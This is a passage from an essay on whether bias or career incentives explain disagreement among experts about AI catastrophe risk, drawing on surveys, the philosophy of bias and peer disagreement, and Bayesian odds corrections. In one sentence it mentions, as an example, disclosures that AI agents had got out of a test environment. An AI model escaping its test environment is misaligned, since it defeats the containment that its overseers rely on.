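Selection effects can make pay appear to influence beliefs when it doesn't. Imagine 100 employees whose pay has no influence on what they believe. Over a year, 5 of them become much more worried about AI for good reasons, 5 become much less worried, and 90 stay the same. The 5 who became more worried resign. A journalist who interviews everyone who left will find that they all became more worried, and may conclude that working for the company had kept their estimates of the risk down. The journalist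 doesn't hear from the 5 who became less worried, because they stayed at the company.

Leaving also replaces old incentives with new ones. Someone who resigns with a public warning would find it embarrassing to retract the warning, and may soon work with people who admire them for it. They may also have a grievance against their former employer. If their estimate of the risk rises further in the following year, a moderate can attribute the rise to these new pressures as easily as a pessimist can to the end of the old ones.

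The resignations are also better evidence about companies than about worldviews. Robinson complained about OpenAI's culture, but someone who gives the benign model 80% could make the same complaint, and someone who gives it 3% could stay at OpenAI. Coxon did speak of extinction, but a person with almost any weighting could say that AI could cause it. Neither statement includes the before-and-after estimate that an observer would need.

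A cleaner comparison would follow people whose incentives changed for reasons unrelated to their beliefs. An AI company might close a research team to save money, or a campaign group might lose its main donor. If salaries had been lowering estimates of risk at the company, its former staff should gradually become more worried than similar colleagues who kept their jobs. If a pessimistic employer had been raising estimates, people who had to leave the campaign group should become less worried. The gift of cryptocurrency that made Yudkowsky less dependent on his salary resembles such a change. He has remained a pessimist, which is some evidence against a financial motive but hardly any against a motive of identity or reputation, since the money changed neither.

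### Not having heard the arguments

People may also disagree about AI because some of them have never studied the case for danger. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, tested this by surveying 111 people who worked on or studied AI, most of them academics. Respondents reported how well they knew various concepts and how far they agreed with statements such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

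Many respondents did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. About 63% had never heard of *instrumental convergence* or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. Respondents who knew such concepts worried more. Of those familiar with *scalable oversight*, meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

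If unfamiliarity explains low concern, there is no need to suppose that anyone is protecting a career. The survey also allows a rough check on the career charge. On a five-point scale, people in industry agreed slightly more than academics that the risks are overstated (3.57 against 3.27). With so few industry respondents, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Industry respondents agreed slightly less than academics that safety work slows progress and wastes time (1.86 against 2.29).

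The link between familiarity and concern is weaker than Field's conclusion suggests. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Some of the correlation may come from the safety researchers in the sample, who knew the terms and worried far more than everyone else. There were only about ten of them, mostly from the fellowship that funded the survey. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and those already interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply.

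Cause and effect could also run the other way. A person who finds the danger implausible has little reason to read about it. Someone who finds it frightening may prefer not to, in which case their unfamiliarity would be motivated. Both sides also had gaps in their knowledge, since the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about the technical side of machine learning.

Field also asked participants to read a short passage, which was either a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a vivid scenario of the near future, or a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Agreement with the statements barely changed, and the differences between passages were too small to distinguish from chance. This suggests that unfamiliarity isn't the whole explanation, but a few minutes' reading can't replace years of missing background, and a general passage may not address a particular reader's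 objection.

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that people's belief in conspiracy theories fell substantially and lastingly after an AI system discussed the evidence with them and answered their particular reasons. The paper notes that many people had thought such believers were impervious to evidence because they wanted the theories to be true. Researchers could try the same with AI experts who doubt the danger, and with pessimists who have never met a careful answer to their own main argument. If some changed their minds, missing information would explain at least part of their earlier view. For those who didn't, a motive would be only one possible explanation, since they might have a different prior or the answer might not have been good enough.

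## How far a proven bias should change an estimate

Even if everyone agreed that a particular moderate or pessimist had reasoned from a motive, other people would still have to decide what to do with that person's estimate. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, breaks the usual response into two steps. We first conclude that the person is biased about the question, and then that we should put less trust in what they report about it. Most of the difficulty is in establishing the bias, because a bias is a tendency to go wrong, and one answer, right or wrong, isn't enough to show a tendency.

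### Four routes to calling an opponent biased

The quickest way to conclude that an opponent is biased is to start from one's own answer. Suppose a pessimist is sure that the benign model deserves a weight of 3%, and a moderate who is just as clever and has read the same papers gives it 30%. The pessimist concludes that the moderate must be biased, but the moderate can say the same about the pessimist. Ballantyne rejects this reasoning because it would let anyone dismiss any opponent, even one who knows far more than they do.

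*Disagreement and Public Controversy* (Christensen, 2014) gives the example of two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic who work out their equal shares of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. The friend who got $43 would be wrong to dismiss the other answer on the ground that the share is $43, because the disagreement casts doubt on that calculation. Any reason to trust one friend more has to be independent of the disputed calculations.

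The philosopher Thomas Kelly is more permissive. According to The Portobello Bookshop's summary of his book *Bias*, he thinks reason often requires us to regard people who disagree with us as biased, even when we know nothing about their minds. Someone sure of the 3% may have to regard people who keep giving 30% as biased. But that conclusion depends on the 3% being right, so it can't be used to defend the 3%.

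A charge of bias has a better basis when the evidence leaves no room for disagreement. Some members of the Flat Earth Society know about the photographs from space and still deny that the earth is round. The evidence doesn't settle how much weight to give the benign model. Lohn (2026) points out in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that there is little empirical evidence about AI catastrophe, so experts often rely on their best guesses. Denial of clear evidence can therefore support a charge of bias only on narrower claims. Someone who read two companies' disclosures that AI agents had got out of a test environment, and still denied that it had ever happened, would look biased about that question but might still be right about the benign model.

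Charges in the AI debate more often rest on a known source of bias. In Christensen's example, a listener at a school music contest thinks that Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man in the next seat thinks the opposite, but he turns out to be Aksel's father. Parents tend to overrate their children, as the father would probably admit, so the listener can discount his opinion without relying on their own judgment of the performances. Similarly, a salary from an AI company could be a reason to discount a moderate's opinion, and fifteen years of public warnings could be a reason to discount a pessimist's.

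Ballantyne then supposes that the father is a professional contest judge, trained to avoid favouring his own students. In that case, the fact that he is a father no longer shows that he is biased. Before discounting someone, a listener should therefore look for anything that might counteract the bias, which people who already suspect an opponent rarely do. The gift meant to leave Yudkowsky freer to change his mind might counteract a bias, as might a moderate's years of arguing with pessimists before taking a job.

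People also judge sources of bias badly. They sometimes expect others to be more self-serving than those people really are, and they tend to explain behaviour by character when the situation explains it better. A cyclist who crashes looks reckless to someone who doesn't know the cyclist was late for an appointment. The accuser may also have the same source of bias. A pessimist who discounts a moderate's estimate because the moderate has a reputation to protect must discount their own estimate for the same reason.

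A whole camp is even harder to discount this way. Many moderates have never worked for an AI company, and many pessimists have no public record to defend. Christensen, drawing on the philosopher Maja Spener, notes that someone who knows they are sober and sincere might reasonably suspect that one friend who disagrees is drunk or joking. But they can't plausibly suspect this of everyone on the other side and nobody on their own.

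The remaining route is to reason that one side must be biased, and since mine isn't, yours must be. The philosopher Richard Fumerton has defended partly discounting his opponents because he thinks he knows himself better than many academics know themselves, though he admits that this risks making him sound like "a bit of a jerk". A pessimist may feel neutral because they hate their own conclusion, and a moderate because they stand between two extremes. The experiments on the bias blind spot suggest that biased people would feel neutral too.

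Ballantyne compares them to a pilot flying a small plane above 10,000 feet who has worked out how much fuel is left. Lack of oxygen at that height can ruin a person's reasoning even though it still feels normal. Redoing the sum won't reassure the pilot much, because the same brain does the checking. The pilot needs an oxygen detector. In an experiment by the physiologist J. S. Haldane and colleagues, two scientists sat in a low-pressure chamber until onlookers saw that they had turned blue and let in air. One of the pair's notes, barely legible, complains about the interruption.

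The pilot should trust the fuel calculation less, but has no new reason to think the tank is nearly empty. A moderate or pessimist who suspects a bias is in the same position, and needs a check that doesn't rely on how their reasoning feels, such as scored forecasts or promises made in advance. For politics, a reader of Slate Star Codex suggested looking back at one's reactions to scandals. Someone who always finds their own side's scandals trivial and the other side's outrageous should trust themselves less on harder questions.

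Kelly thinks a person who really is unbiased is generally better placed to resist such doubts. The review of *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects with the case of a man who has an inborn sense of direction but no evidence that he has it. When he is blindfolded and spun around, he points north ten times out of ten, but from his own point of view he is guessing. Likewise, an unbiased moderate who can't show their lack of bias may be right but have no more reason for confidence than a biased one.

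### Why bias weakens testimony without reversing it

When people have only an expert's word to go on, a bias matters because it changes the likelihood ratio of what the expert says. Suppose a newcomer gives the benign model a 10% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 9, and hears an expert endorse it. If the expert would endorse the model 80% of the time when it is right and 20% when it is wrong, the likelihood ratio is 4, and the newcomer's odds become 4 to 9, or about 31%.

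Now suppose the expert wants the model to be right, and would endorse it 96% of the time if it is right and 72% of the time if it is wrong. The ratio of these rates falls to 1.33, and the endorsement raises the newcomer's estimate from 10% to only about 13%.

| Expert | Endorses the model if it is right | Endorses it if it is wrong | Newcomer's weight after an endorsement | Newcomer's weight after a rejection |
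| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No known bias | 80% | 20% | 31% | 3% |
| Leans towards the model | 96% | 72% | 13% | 2% |
| Endorses it whatever the truth | 100% | 100% | 10% | Never happens |

Even if the newcomer fully discounts the endorsement, their estimate stays at 10%, where it started. The endorsement would count against the benign model only if the expert were more likely to endorse the model when it was wrong than when it was right. Wanting the model to be true doesn't normally have that effect. A company might issue reassurances mainly when its own tests had alarmed it, but that would be strategic talk rather than motivated reasoning.

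A newcomer who has moved to 31% and then learns about the bias should come down to 13%. In the two-worldview example, their estimate of catastrophe would have fallen from 89% to 71% and would now rise to 87%. That rise only removes reassurance that the expert's word never justified, though it could feel like new evidence of danger.

The same holds for pessimists. If a pessimist's rejection of the benign model is evidence against it with a likelihood ratio of 4, the newcomer's estimate should fall from 10% to about 3%. If the pessimist turns out to be defending a reputation and the ratio is only 1.33, the estimate should be about 8%. If the testimony is worthless, the estimate should stay at 10% and not rise above it, because bias among pessimists is not evidence that AI is safe.

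The last column of the table shows why ignoring biased experts altogether would be a mistake. When the expert who leans towards the benign model rejects it, the newcomer should change their estimate slightly more than if an expert with no known bias had rejected it.

### Arguments that don't depend on their author

Motives matter much less when people can check an argument for themselves. In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. On their word alone, the geologist is far more believable. But if both give full technical arguments, and a competent reader finds them equally good, the geologist keeps at most a small advantage.

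Yudkowsky explains this with a garden sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night. When it is running, there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put that chance at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is running should put it at 90%, and finding out that it is night adds nothing. In the same way, an expert's belief is a clue that good arguments exist, and it adds nothing once a reader knows all the arguments:

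P(true | arguments, expert's belief) = P(true | arguments).

A motive can change what the expert believes, but this reader no longer relies on the expert's belief. If a pessimist finds a real flaw in a company's safety test because they want to embarrass the company, the flaw is still there. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, which is sceptical of expert warnings, cautions that people can use their intelligence to dismiss unwelcome evidence. It still recommends judging the argument on its merits, whoever makes it.

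But readers can only partly check arguments about AI catastrophe. In the invented version of Carlsmith's argument from the first section, they can confirm that six steps at 60% multiply to about 5%, but not that 60% is the right probability for each step. If motivated reasoning had raised each figure to 70%, the result would be about 12%, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal the bias.

Yudkowsky allows for this kind of case. Judging a step in an argument may take intuitions that come only from decades of experience, and a good expert is more likely to know about counterevidence that the argument leaves out. One commenter objected that people rarely present full technical cases, and that the arguments they give are often a small part of what convinced them.

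Motives also affect what people leave out. Ballantyne mentions a juror who knows that a lawyer will have looked for experts who favour the client. The juror may reasonably discount those experts even if each is honest. Likewise, readers of a company's safety report can examine the tests it describes but not those it omits. They can give full credit to what they have checked, treat the rest as testimony, and discount that testimony for the company's interest in the result. They can also ask the company's critics what is missing.

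### Correcting one's own estimate

People who discover a bias in themselves can correct for it by dividing or multiplying their odds, for example by 2.3, Herd's rough guess for a fairly careful thinker. Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of catastrophe at 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, and learns that bias has inflated those odds by this factor:

19 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 8.3, or about 89%.

A moderate who puts the chance at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, learns that bias has deflated theirs by the same factor:

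0.25 × 2.3 ≈ 0.58, or about 37%.

The gap between them narrows from 75 percentage points to about 53. The pessimist's estimate of the chance of avoiding catastrophe more than doubles, from 5% to 11%. The table shows the same correction with Herd's factors for other kinds of thinker.

| Bias each person removes | Pessimist, starting at 95% | Moderate, starting at 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.39 (very careful about bias) | 93% | 26% |
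| 2.3 (careful only in choosing evidence) | 89% | 37% |
| 6.6 (typical participant in a study) | 74% | 62% |
| 44.7 (highly motivated, in an echo chamber) | 30% | 92% |

If each removed a bias factor of 8.7, the two would agree at about 69%. If each removed the largest factor, they would roughly swap estimates. Their odds differ by a factor of 76, so bias explains the whole gap only if their two bias factors multiply to at least 76. The factors needn't be equal, because a large one can make up for a small one. If both had the bias of a typical participant in Herd's study, the product would be only about 44, and the rest of their disagreement would need another cause.

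The correction also depends on which number the bias affected. The calculation above assumes it affected the overall estimate. If it affected only the weight on the benign model, a pessimist who gives that model 3% should raise the weight to 6.6%, which lowers their estimate of catastrophe only from 95% to 92%. A moderate who gives it 30% should lower the weight to 16%, which raises their estimate from 72% to 84%.

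In practice, people rarely know how large their bias is, or even its direction. A pessimist whose estimate is 95% might think it equally likely that bias has raised or lowered their odds by a factor of 2.3. Averaging the two corrected figures, 89% and 98%, gives about 93%. By the same method, a moderate whose estimate is 20% would move to about 23%. A vague suspicion of bias therefore justifies only a small move towards the middle.

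Trying harder to be fair may not help either. Ballantyne cites the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke, who think people can correct a bias only if they are aware of it, can control it, understand how it works and want to remove it. They doubt that even psychologists who know the research can do this. People who try the standard exercise of arguing against their own first judgement often end up more convinced that they were right. Someone who has already allowed for a bias shouldn't do so again, because dividing the pessimist's odds by 2.3 a second time would lower the estimate from 89% to 78%.

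### If lasting disagreement means that everyone is biased

Some philosophers think that disagreement among experts is a reason to suspect bias. A participant in the discussion of *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* holds a mild version of this view, that strong expert disagreement is a sign that one is probably overconfident. The participant adds that people should be suspicious of any argument that implies equally expert opponents are just being foolish.

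Bernáth and Tőzsér (2021), in *The biased nature of philosophical beliefs in the light of peer disagreement*, go much further. They consider Peter van Inwagen and David Lewis, who disagreed about whether free will is possible if the past determines everything we do. Each understood the other's arguments, and van Inwagen could not believe that Lewis was stupid, incompetent or dishonest. If the two were equal in evidence, ability and resistance to bias, their disagreement must come from something that has no bearing on the truth, such as a desire, an upbringing or a bold temperament, and both beliefs are biased. People with less expertise are no better placed, so everyone has a strong reason to be less confident.

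Carlsmith and Soares might seem to fit this pattern. One could object that they have different evidence or intuitions, but Bernáth and Tőzsér would ask why. In their view, either one camp is superior, which neither can show without begging the question, or both are biased.

Their argument wouldn't prove either charge of motivated reasoning, though, because they use "bias" very broadly. Someone who gives the benign model 3% only because a pessimist happened to teach them about AI would count as biased, even if they didn't want the model to be wrong.

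According to Bernáth and Tőzsér, a person who was certain of the argument should drop to 50% on the disputed claim, as if they had tossed a coin. Someone less certain should drop by less. For example, suppose a pessimist and a moderate each think there is a 70% chance that the argument is sound. The pessimist was 97% sure that the benign model is wrong, and now averages that figure with the coin toss:

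0.70 × 50% + 0.30 × 97% ≈ 64%.

The moderate, who was 70% sure, drops to 56%. The moderate's estimate of catastrophe falls from 72% to 59% and the other person's falls from 95% to 66%, which narrows the gap between them from 23 points to 7.

This result requires exactly two options. If people counted slow progress and easy alignment as separate benign models, the pessimistic model would get a probability of one third instead of one half. Bernáth and Tőzsér also had in mind questions that scientists can't answer, whereas new AI systems keep providing evidence about alignment. The two philosophers don't accept their own conclusion, partly because experts will disagree about the Bias Argument too, and if the argument is right, that disagreement is a reason to doubt it, but they can't find a premise to give up.

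Békefi (2023), in *Self-Favoring Theories and the Bias Argument*, rejects the inference that if the experts are biased, everyone else is too. Some worldviews imply that the people who hold them are better judges of whether they are true. Békefi's example is a form of Protestantism which teaches that sin has damaged people's ability to assess the evidence for it, and that God has partly restored this ability in believers. If that is true, a believer with no philosophical training can judge this evidence better than a distinguished unbeliever. Nobody can say which of them is the better judge without first deciding whether the religion is true, so the believer has no reason to defer to the experts or share their bias.

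Worldviews about AI could take a similar form. A pessimist might hold that only people who have outgrown ordinary optimism can see the danger, and a moderate might hold that only people who work with AI systems every day understand them. Neither claim follows from the worldview itself, because either worldview could be right even if its holders reasoned badly. Each side would have to defend its claim to better judgement separately, with evidence the other side could examine.

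Békefi also limits the reply. It does not challenge the premise that the leading experts are equals, so it would not help Carlsmith or Soares. Better judgement on one side might explain why one person says 60% and another says 40%, but perhaps not why one says 90% and the other 10%. In odds, those differences are factors of about 2 and 81. The moderate's weight and the pessimist's differ by a factor of 14, which lies between the two. Someone whose worldview protects them from the Bias Argument must still answer direct evidence that the worldview is false.
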